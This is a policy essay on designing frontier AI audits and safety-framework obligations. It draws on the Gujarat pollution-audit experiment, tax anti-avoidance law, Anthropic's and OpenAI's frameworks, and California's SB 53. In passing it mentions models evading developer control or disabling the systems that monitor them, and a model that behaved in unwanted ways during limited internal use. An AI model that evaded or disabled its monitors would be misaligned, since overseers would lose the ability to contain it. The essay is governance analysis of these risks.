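Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

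But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions over two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes.

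1. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

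The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of those plants, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
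| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants with assigned auditors also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference comes from a few very high readings at the other plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

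The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant risked punishment.

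### What would carry over to AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although something else could have changed at the same time.

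The parts of the reform also seem to depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one even when the fee comes from a central pool. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, and without repeat readings an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. A legislature that copied only one part couldn't count on the same result.

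AI has far fewer auditors to assign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. If only two teams can assess biological risks, assigning one at random doesn't change much.

There is also no agreed way to measure most of the risks. In Gujarat, the colleges could test the same chimney with the same method. But if two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator can't easily tell who is wrong, so it can't pay them for accuracy.

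But AI auditors also report many ordinary facts, such as when engineers began using a model, who could access its weights, and whether a test used the settings the company described. These facts often determine whether a company kept a promise or complied only literally. A second team could recheck a random sample of them without having to judge how dangerous the model is. Such rechecking is the part of the Gujarat reform that is easiest to apply to AI.

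### Who selects the auditor and who pays

Someone who designs an audit has to decide who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, what standard applies, who receives the report, and what happens after a bad finding.

Illinois has made some of these choices in law. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, and the law has detailed requirements on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the developer hires the auditor, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. Gujarat's original system also had formal safeguards but let the client choose the auditor. Illinois may do better because its audit reports will attract more attention, but its auditors will still have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

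A regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list instead. It shouldn't change the auditor every year, since a new team might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors must do a lot of work to understand a new client.

A specialist AI auditor can't easily be financially independent of its clients. In other industries, a client can count as a threat to an auditor's independence if it pays more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same fee would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, so one auditor would have to check most of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may need to be higher for AI.

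A central pool, funded by a levy on developers, could pay auditors so that no single developer can withdraw an auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers and business customers as possible payers. They don't yet recommend any of these models because there is little evidence on how well the models work.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. An evaluator funded by charity still needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and may soften its criticism to keep that access. A legal right of access would address this more directly than a new way of paying evaluators.

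### What the auditor can see

An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model can't tell how engineers used it before release. To check that, the auditor needs usage logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards to learn how dangerous it would be if they failed.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Putting the weights on an auditor's computers creates another copy that someone could steal. An auditor who works for several developers might also reveal one developer's valuable training method to another, even by accident.

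Some of these risks are manageable. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers it has secured, and different people can examine different secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe software, tried out with Anthropic and UK AISI, that lets an evaluator run tests without either side exposing its secrets to the other. But the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so nobody has shown that the software works for a frontier model.

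For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. This suggests that secrecy is partly negotiable, though all four companies took part voluntarily.

Developers also worry about reviewers' expertise. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected to a proposed audit requirement because there were no recognised standards for such audits and no system for licensing the auditors. This is a serious problem if auditors must give a confident verdict on a model's safety, since a poor auditor could approve a dangerous model or make a company spend months on useless precautions. It matters much less for checking dates, logs and access controls, which auditors in other industries already do.

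Some information will remain too sensitive to share, but if a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, the company could pass the audit by withholding the worst evidence.

### What standard applies and what follows

An audit can check a company against its own promises or against an outside standard. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the Illinois audits will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. That should expose plain breaches, but a company could make its audit easier by promising less. An auditor who checks only the wording would also approve conduct that follows the wording but defeats its purpose.

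Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also consider regulation and the industry's best practices. Until those practices are clearer, a law could require the auditor to answer separately whether the company followed the text and whether its conduct controlled the risk the text was meant to address. The second answer would often be uncertain, but a company that had used an untested model for eight months could no longer point to a clean audit.

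The full report should go to the board and the regulator as well as the executives, who might otherwise keep bad news to themselves. The public can get a version without the sensitive details. A bad finding needs a consequence, such as a deadline for fixing the problem and a ban on wider use of the model until the auditor has checked the fix.

An audit also goes out of date when the company changes its systems. If an auditor approves a model on 1 March and the company connects the model to its servers on 8 March, the approval doesn't cover that new use. The auditor should state which model, safeguards and uses an approval covers, and the company should need a new review when any of them changes significantly.

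### External review at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full review by outside experts if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the redactions stop outside readers from judging whether they agree with its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of any report.

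Even for a model past the research threshold, a review is therefore compulsory only if the redactions are significant or the trust requests one. A company could avoid the first condition by leaving important evidence out of the original report, because there would then be nothing to redact. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has done this, and it promises candid reports in its policy. Still, it would be safer to require a review for every report on a model past the threshold.

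Anthropic's table of plans for that threshold lists external review without mentioning redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises other parts of the policy and adds no plans. The footnote should at least prevent an argument like the one over the table in OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They also shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Taken literally, that wording would allow a team that earned 90% of its income from AI developers. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewers.

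Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. It doesn't promise them access to models, internal records or staff, so they can examine its reasoning more easily than its facts. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have already approved the report.

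Anthropic may redact the public version to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the rewritten policy has an entire appendix redacted. Since July, the company has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to justify each one briefly. The reviewers also assess the redactions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) saw a report with and without its redactions and found them justified on balance.

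A later review shows that a reviewer can be critical under these arrangements. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

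METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it wrote that the evidence in the report was inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review probably improved the report, but the review came too late to affect the release. The policy also sets no required response to a bad review. The main penalty is embarrassment, which may matter less to a company with a large commercial lead.

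Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it checks literal compliance. It could find that a report was late, but not that a report filed on time missed the main danger.

### Accredited auditors or licensed verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for a permanent system. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, led the work through AVERI, a non-profit institute he launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits, as Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI's funders include employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder, and several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out audits. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though they don't make the proposal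 wrong.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and review the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

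| Choice | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic's external review | AVERI-led proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Open, but with standard terms to discourage shopping for lenient auditors |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Not specified | Open, preferably not the audited company |
| What access? | Visits to the plant | The report and some answers | Models, records and staff, with more access at higher levels |
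| What standard? | Legal pollution limits | The quality of the report's evidence and reasoning | The company's claims and policies, regulation and best practice |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | Anthropic and the public | The board, executives and sometimes regulators, with a shorter public version |
| What follows a bad finding? | Possible penalties from the regulator | Nothing specified | Depends on the law, insurers and customers |

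Brundage and colleagues would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could inspect AI auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. This oversight is needed because a client may be pleased with a lenient audit and the public rarely sees how the auditor reached a conclusion.

Another approach gives private organisations more of the regulator's job. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, had a voluntary version, in which developers certified by an approved private body would get some protection in court.

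Licensed verifiers could hire experts faster than a government agency and try different methods. But developers would choose among them, so verifiers might compete by being lenient, and legal protection would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. The government could revoke licences, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they risked losing their certification. Licensing is more likely to work if the government assigns verifiers to companies itself and regularly rechecks their findings.

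### What employees can see

Even a good auditor sees only part of a company, so employees are an important second check. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

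No single group found most of the frauds, so a regulator shouldn't rely on only one. The figures cover only detected frauds, and an accounting fraud differs from a poorly tested AI model. But employees have a similar advantage in both cases because they see what happens before anyone writes a report. For example, an AI engineer knows when colleagues began using a model, and outsiders often can't find that out.

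Employees who expose fraud can suffer for it. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities changed. Rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. AI safety failures may not involve stolen public money, so rewards for reporting them would have to come from elsewhere, such as the penalties a company pays.

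Some states protect AI whistleblowers by law, and Anthropic has its own reporting system. Its staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. But in July 2026 the company stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. This protects secrets better, but fewer people may be able to notice that a report is misleading.

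Anthropic's reporting system is for noncompliance, although staff can also ask informally about possible violations. An engineer who sees the company follow the words of the policy while defeating its purpose may have no violation to report. A drafter can fix this by protecting employees who report a serious risk in good faith, whether or not the company has broken a rule, and by letting them report it directly to the regulator.

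## Write the purpose into the obligation and control its amendment

An engineer can hardly report that a company has defeated the purpose of a promise if nobody wrote the purpose down. Even when it is written down, someone needs the power to act on it. In tax and accounting, an anti-avoidance clause provides that power by letting an authority look past the legal form of an arrangement to its substance or purpose. The authority can then win a case against a company that followed the wording of a rule, whereas it would ordinarily have to show that the company violated the wording.

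Suppose again that a company uses a model internally for eight months before testing it. The duty to test a model "before release" would apply differently under the three main designs.

| Design | Example | Effect on the eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Substance over form | FRS 5, the British standard on reporting the substance of transactions | The authority can treat heavy internal use as a release |
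| Overriding standard | The duty to give "a true and fair view" in company accounts | The company must test earlier if waiting would defeat the standard, whatever "release" means |
| General anti-avoidance rule | The UK's 2013 tax rule | The authority can ignore the delay if the company arranged it to avoid the test |

The third design depends partly on why the company acted. If nobody there had thought about internal use, a general anti-avoidance rule might not apply, even though the risk would be the same.

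### The UK's double reasonableness test

The UK's general anti-avoidance rule, in the Finance Act 2013, covers tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test, and Parliament wanted it to catch only the worst cases. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also decide whether others could reasonably disagree, so a scheme that divides respected advisers probably falls outside the rule.

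The tax authority must ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the rule. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion, which was similar to the bonuses banks once paid in wine.

It is hard to tell whether such rules reduce avoidance, because a scheme that a lawyer talks a client out of leaves no record. The UK tax authority estimates that avoidance costs less than it did in 2013. But Parliament also began making users of some schemes pay the disputed tax up front, so the drop isn't due to the general rule alone. Australia had a general rule for years before promoters there sold the artificial investment schemes that McBarnet mentions. The rule evidently didn't deter them, although the tax office later challenged the schemes.

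### Strong powers that regulators rarely used

A more detailed test comes from British accounting, where McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied what happened after regulators gained sweeping powers against creative compliance.

The principle in FRS 5 was simple, but it took nine years and four drafts to become a standard. Critics called it vague, uncertain and impractical, and companies wanted to know how it would apply to particular deals. The drafters responded with detailed examples. Some advisers then treated the examples as new rules that they could design deals around.

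The Financial Reporting Review Panel, an enforcement body, started work in 1991. If it successfully challenged a company's accounts in court, a judge could order the directors to pay personally for correcting them. The panel announced that it would act against misleading accounts even when there was "room for forensic argument as to technical compliance".

When McBarnet wrote in 2001, it had never used the "true and fair" standard that way. It had used FRS 5 only once, against a small company, and had taken no case to court. It mostly dealt with companies that had themselves invoked "true and fair" to depart from a specific rule, and it tended to make them follow the rule. McBarnet feared that this taught companies to put the rules first.

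McBarnet doubted that the panel's powers had frightened companies into behaving and so left it with little to do, since others still regarded many accounting practices as "sailing close to the wind". Her interviews suggest that the panel had reasons to be cautious. If it lost a case, other companies would copy the winner, and even if it won, the judge's reasoning might help someone else. "A daft judge can kill a standard," one regulator said. The panel's chairman also thought its powers "draconian" and worried about overriding what Parliament had written.

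An unused power can still deter companies that don't know how far it reaches. McBarnet accepts this, but warns that the effect fades if the regulator never acts. Her study doesn't measure how much creative accounting the powers prevented, so it can't show that they failed, but it does show that a regulator can have an anti-avoidance clause and not use it.

### The deadlocked joint venture

Companies also found ways around the broader wording. After the orphan subsidiaries of the 1980s, Parliament required a company to include another business in its group accounts if it had a "participating interest" in that business and actually exercised control over it. Legislators refused to define control more precisely because they didn't want to help anyone avoid the rule.

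Advisers focused on the words "actually exercised". Two companies would each take half of a joint venture, so that either could block the other, and then claim that neither exercised control. If the venture borrowed £200 million, both companies would benefit from the money, but on this argument neither would have to add the debt to its group accounts.

Some companies complied with the "true and fair" standard only in the notes to their accounts, where they explained their real position. They left the main figures as the specific rules required. Analysts and banks calculate debt ratios from those figures, so the misleading figures still determined how much a company could borrow. An AI company could similarly disclose a serious doubt about a model deep in a safety report without changing the rating that determines the model's safeguards. A drafter should therefore apply the purpose to the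 rating as well as to the disclosure.

### How a judgment against avoidance helped the next schemes

In the *Ramsay* case of 1981, a company made a taxable gain and wanted a loss to set against it. It made two loans at 11% interest to a company it owned, then raised one rate to 22% and cut the other to zero. The 22% loan became more valuable, and the company sold it at a profit that it claimed was tax-free. But the borrower now owed more interest and was worth less, so the company claimed a loss on its shares in the borrower. The profit and the loss roughly cancelled out, but only the loss was supposed to count for tax.

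The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the transactions as a whole and rejected the loss. The judges remarked that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". According to McBarnet, advisers took these remarks as instructions. They gave later schemes a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes, and added delays and some uncertainty about whether each step would happen.

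Tax officials grew protective of the ruling, and inspectors needed permission from headquarters to rely on it. Officials also negotiated with lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies over when to apply it.

A ruling on AI could go the same way. If a regulator decided that internal use counted as a release because 500 engineers had used the model for eight months, the next company might stop at 400 engineers and seven months, and keep minutes describing their work as testing. The regulator has to give reasons, but it can base them on what the untested model could do rather than on a list of suspicious features.

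### The rule-of-law objection

Lawyers and accountants objected on principle to *Ramsay* and FRS 5, arguing that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. Under an anti-avoidance clause, someone can follow every word of a statute and still lose because an official dislikes the result. If the official's view is new, the person is judged by a standard that nobody had announced. An official with that much discretion can also treat two similar companies differently.

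McBarnet agrees that the uncertainty is a concern, but replies that legislators resorted to these clauses because people had abused more specific rules. Someone who pays ordinary wages in money has little to fear from a rule against paying in gold. The double reasonableness test and the panel also protect taxpayers whose position is reasonably arguable. An authority can limit the unfairness of a new interpretation by cancelling the advantage without a penalty the first time. The UK rule worked this way until Parliament added a 60% penalty in 2016.

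Another reply is to let a company describe its plan and get a ruling from the authority before it acts. This addresses uncertainty and retroactivity, but companies can use the rulings to plan avoidance. British tax officials often received questions about "hypothetical" deals from unnamed clients. They disliked answering, though they learned from the questions what advisers were planning. Companies sometimes treated the officials' failure to challenge a practice as approval.

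An Australian review called for the authorities to provide clarity without "mapping the minefield". As McBarnet points out, that only restates the problem. The problem should be smaller for frontier AI because it has so few developers. A regulator could rule on one model and one set of uses, with an expiry date, and state that nobody may rely on the ruling for anything else.

### When the company wrote the words

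The rule-of-law objection is much weaker when a company wrote its own safety framework. A taxpayer can complain that the state wrote an unclear law and then punished people for misreading it, but OpenAI wrote both parts of the table at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In contract law, courts sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have made it clear.

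This also makes double reasonableness a poor test for safety frameworks. OpenAI's reading of its table had some support elsewhere in the document, so it might well have passed as a reasonable position. Giving a taxpayer the benefit of the doubt may cost the state some revenue, but when a developer gets the benefit of the doubt, other people bear the risk.

OpenAI controls both the wording and the interpretation of its Preparedness Framework. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that decides unclear cases, for one-year terms. The group also reviews proposed amendments, but leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group (OpenAI, 2025). The board can reverse decisions.

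Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". His point was that compliance should be easy. But a company that can change its plan as needed can also lower its own standard, as long as it does so before it acts.

A company can also amend its framework too late. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, acknowledged that the company needed an approach beyond the current framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later.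 On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

An expectation is less binding than a promise, and many of the new practices were stricter. For example, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about a model is false. But outsiders had to judge the release against a text that no longer matched the company's practices.

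### Five controls on the text

A legislature could leave developers to write their own frameworks but limit how they interpret and change them. Five controls would help.

1. **A stated purpose.** Each duty names the risk it is meant to control, and the company must interpret the duty to serve that purpose. "Reduce catastrophic risk" is too broad to settle anything. "Stop a model from disabling the systems that monitor it" is specific enough to settle many disputes.
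2. **A default reading.** If the wording is unclear, the more protective reading applies until someone outside the company decides otherwise.
3. **A ruling before release.** The company can ask a regulator or independent panel to settle the meaning, which should take days or weeks. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the default reading stays in force.
4. **A notice period.** The company publishes any weaker term at least 30 days before it takes effect. Stricter terms can apply at once.
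5. **No weaker terms for a model already under assessment.** The company can change the terms for its next model, but not for the one it is testing.

The fourth control would have required OpenAI to publish its reading of the disputed table by 6 January 2026 if it wanted to rely on that reading when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. That would have given critics time to object and a regulator time to ask questions.

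By contrast, OpenAI can currently change a related document before telling the public. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the EU, the company promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. It could have changed that document on 5 February and told the public on 7 March.

The fifth control would prevent changes like Anthropic's in May 2025, when the company narrowed a security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard. But Anthropic had an argument for the change, and a strict freeze could force a company to spend money on a precaution that no longer makes sense. An outside body could grant an exception and publish its reasons.

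All five controls could also encourage companies to promise less. If ambiguity counts against the company that wrote the framework and weaker terms take time to introduce, its safest choice is a short framework with modest duties. The controls therefore need to be paired with a legal minimum that the company can't amend.

### Redrafting the GPT-5.3-Codex trigger

The original duty required safeguards against misalignment when a model with High cybersecurity capability was in "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the duty applied only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. A new version might read as follows.

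1. *Purpose.* A model that can attack computer systems must not be able to defeat the controls OpenAI uses to monitor and contain it.
2. *Trigger.* The duty applies once OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity or can't rule out that rating.
3. *Duty.* Before the model runs with tools on OpenAI's systems, for work, training or evaluation, OpenAI must file a report showing that its safeguards would stop a harmful action before the model completed it.
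4. *Autonomy.* OpenAI may argue in the report that the model lacks long-range autonomy. Without a robust test, it must assume that the model has it.
5. *Exemption.* Up to 25 named testers may use the model on isolated computers for 30 days to gather evidence for the report.
6. *Doubt and changes.* The more protective reading applies until an independent panel rules otherwise. OpenAI can't weaken these terms for a model after its training begins.

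The fourth clause keeps the reasonable part of OpenAI's position, which is that a model may need fewer safeguards if it can't carry out a long attack. But OpenAI would have to make that case with evidence. Without a robust test for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards even if the drafters had accepted its view of the risk, and monitoring after the fact would not have been enough.

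The exemption exists because limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI describes giving staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

Complying would be expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company that wanted to avoid that cost might try the following.

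| Attempt to evade the new wording | Does it work? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use as training or evaluation, not deployment | No | None needed |
| Divide the work among small teams so that no use is "large-scale" | No | None needed |
| Let each of the 25 testers run 1,000 copies of the model | Yes | Limit the number of copies and the computing power |
| Start a new 30-day test for every new version | Yes | Count the days across all versions |
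| Run the model on a partner's computers | Yes | Cover any computers, whoever owns them |
| Let staff use the model before rating it | Yes | Presume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one |
| Raise the score needed for a High rating | Yes | Have an outsider approve the threshold |
| File a weak report | Yes | Give an outside reviewer the power to reject it |
| Rely on a different document | Perhaps | Put the duty in the law |

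The first two attempts fail because the new wording covers every purpose and has no size threshold. Covering every purpose matters in practice because OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training or other run in which models used tools.

Better wording can close the next three gaps, though the purpose clause might already cover some of them. If 25 people ran 25,000 copies of a model for ordinary engineering work, a panel could easily decide that this wasn't testing. But the company might not ask the panel, and outsiders might never learn how many copies were running.

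The presumption about new models helps with late ratings, but it does not immediately cover the first model to reach each level. For example, it would not have covered GPT-5.3-Codex until OpenAI had tested it.

Thresholds are harder to fix, because no wording in the trigger can help much if the company also decides what score sets it off. OpenAI judged that the predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency needed for a High rating. On the benchmark the company uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If OpenAI had required 91%, GPT-5.3-Codex would have fallen short too, and the company could have argued that the duty didn't apply. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose its threshold to get a particular result.

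The report has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance. The redraft specifies what the safeguards must do, but OpenAI could still decide for itself that weak evidence was enough.

In the last attempt, OpenAI would keep the redrafted trigger in the Preparedness Framework, ignore it, and argue that it had broken a voluntary promise rather than a legal duty. It could argue this because it names a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's law. That document covers models deployed externally, but internal ones only "in some cases". The argument might fail, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and California separately prohibits misleading statements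 about compliance. But a company that chooses which of its documents is legally binding can put its most demanding promises in one that isn't.

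## Assess the current laws and agreements clause by clause

Whether a company can do that depends on the law behind its documents. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Seven questions help find where each law or agreement lets a company comply only literally.

1. What effect does it target?
2. Who and what does it cover?
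3. Who writes the detailed duty?
4. Who interprets it?
5. Who checks?
6. Who may amend it?
7. What does a failure cost?

Asking the same questions of every law and agreement makes it harder to judge one by its strengths and another by its weaknesses. Rost (2026) compared six AI governance arrangements this way in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, using criteria from political theory, and warned that another analyst could reasonably rate the borderline cases differently.

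### What SB 53 targets and whom it covers

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced by AGORA defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

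That purpose is fairly specific, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has released the model. But the numbers exclude a lot. If a model carried out ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million of damage, no single incident would reach the threshold, even though the total would be $2 billion.

The coverage rules are better drafted than many. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26, so it couldn't avoid coverage by training in stages. The text doesn't mention the computing that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, so developers may still be able to avoid coverage that way.

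The $500 million revenue test adds up the revenue of all companies under direct or indirect common control, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting into affiliates unless it arranges them in a way that a court wouldn't consider common control. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can act on the advice, but the department is responsible for noticing when the threshold goes out of date.

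### A duty to describe an approach

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and internal use.

The word "approaches" is weak because the developer has to describe what it does about each subject, but there is no minimum for what that must be. On outside assessment, for instance, a company could write that it consults third parties where appropriate. The state can penalise a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the company couldn't leave the page blank, but the state would find it hard to fault a vague paragraph.

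The ten subjects do cover the eight months of internal use in the invented case. A framework must address how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Nobody has defined "extensively", so the company will be the first to decide what it means.

The developer also has some control over when it must report. It must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But one of the ten subjects is how the developer determines when a modification is substantial enough to require that report. A company that sets a high threshold in its framework will have fewer reports to publish.

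### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without controlling how much the company promises. Consider two invented developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework promises | Test for autonomy every 90 days and stop internal use if the score passes 60% | Assess autonomy "periodically" and respond "appropriately" |
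| What the developer does | Tests on day 93, finds 62% and stops the same day | Tests on day 200, finds 75% and carries on |
| Position under SB 53 | It broke its framework by testing three days late | It can argue that it complied |

A is much safer than B but faces more legal risk. The scenario is realistic, since Anthropic reported that a round of evaluations was three days late in the first year under its policy. If SB 53 had been in force, the delay would have been a failure to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so the Attorney General would have little reason to pursue A. But a lawyer reviewing A's next framework would suggest replacing "every 90 days" with something looser.

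It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but gave other reasons. OpenAI named a separate document, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law. Both decisions are consistent with the incentive, but neither company has cited it as a reason.

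Some pressures discourage empty frameworks. A company has to publish its framework, so customers, journalists and its own staff can compare it with a competitor's. The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer is following its framework, so a company with vague duties can't safely describe them as strict.

The ban exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a sincere and reasonable reading of the ambiguous table could therefore protect OpenAI's public statements about compliance. That reading wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards if a court preferred the critics' interpretation.

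SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". But this instruction applies to the Act, not to the framework a company writes under it, and the legislature declared that its intent was "to create more transparency". A judge could easily use this instruction to demand a fuller report, but would have to stretch it to resolve an ambiguity in a developer's own table.

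### The case for SB 53 as a first step

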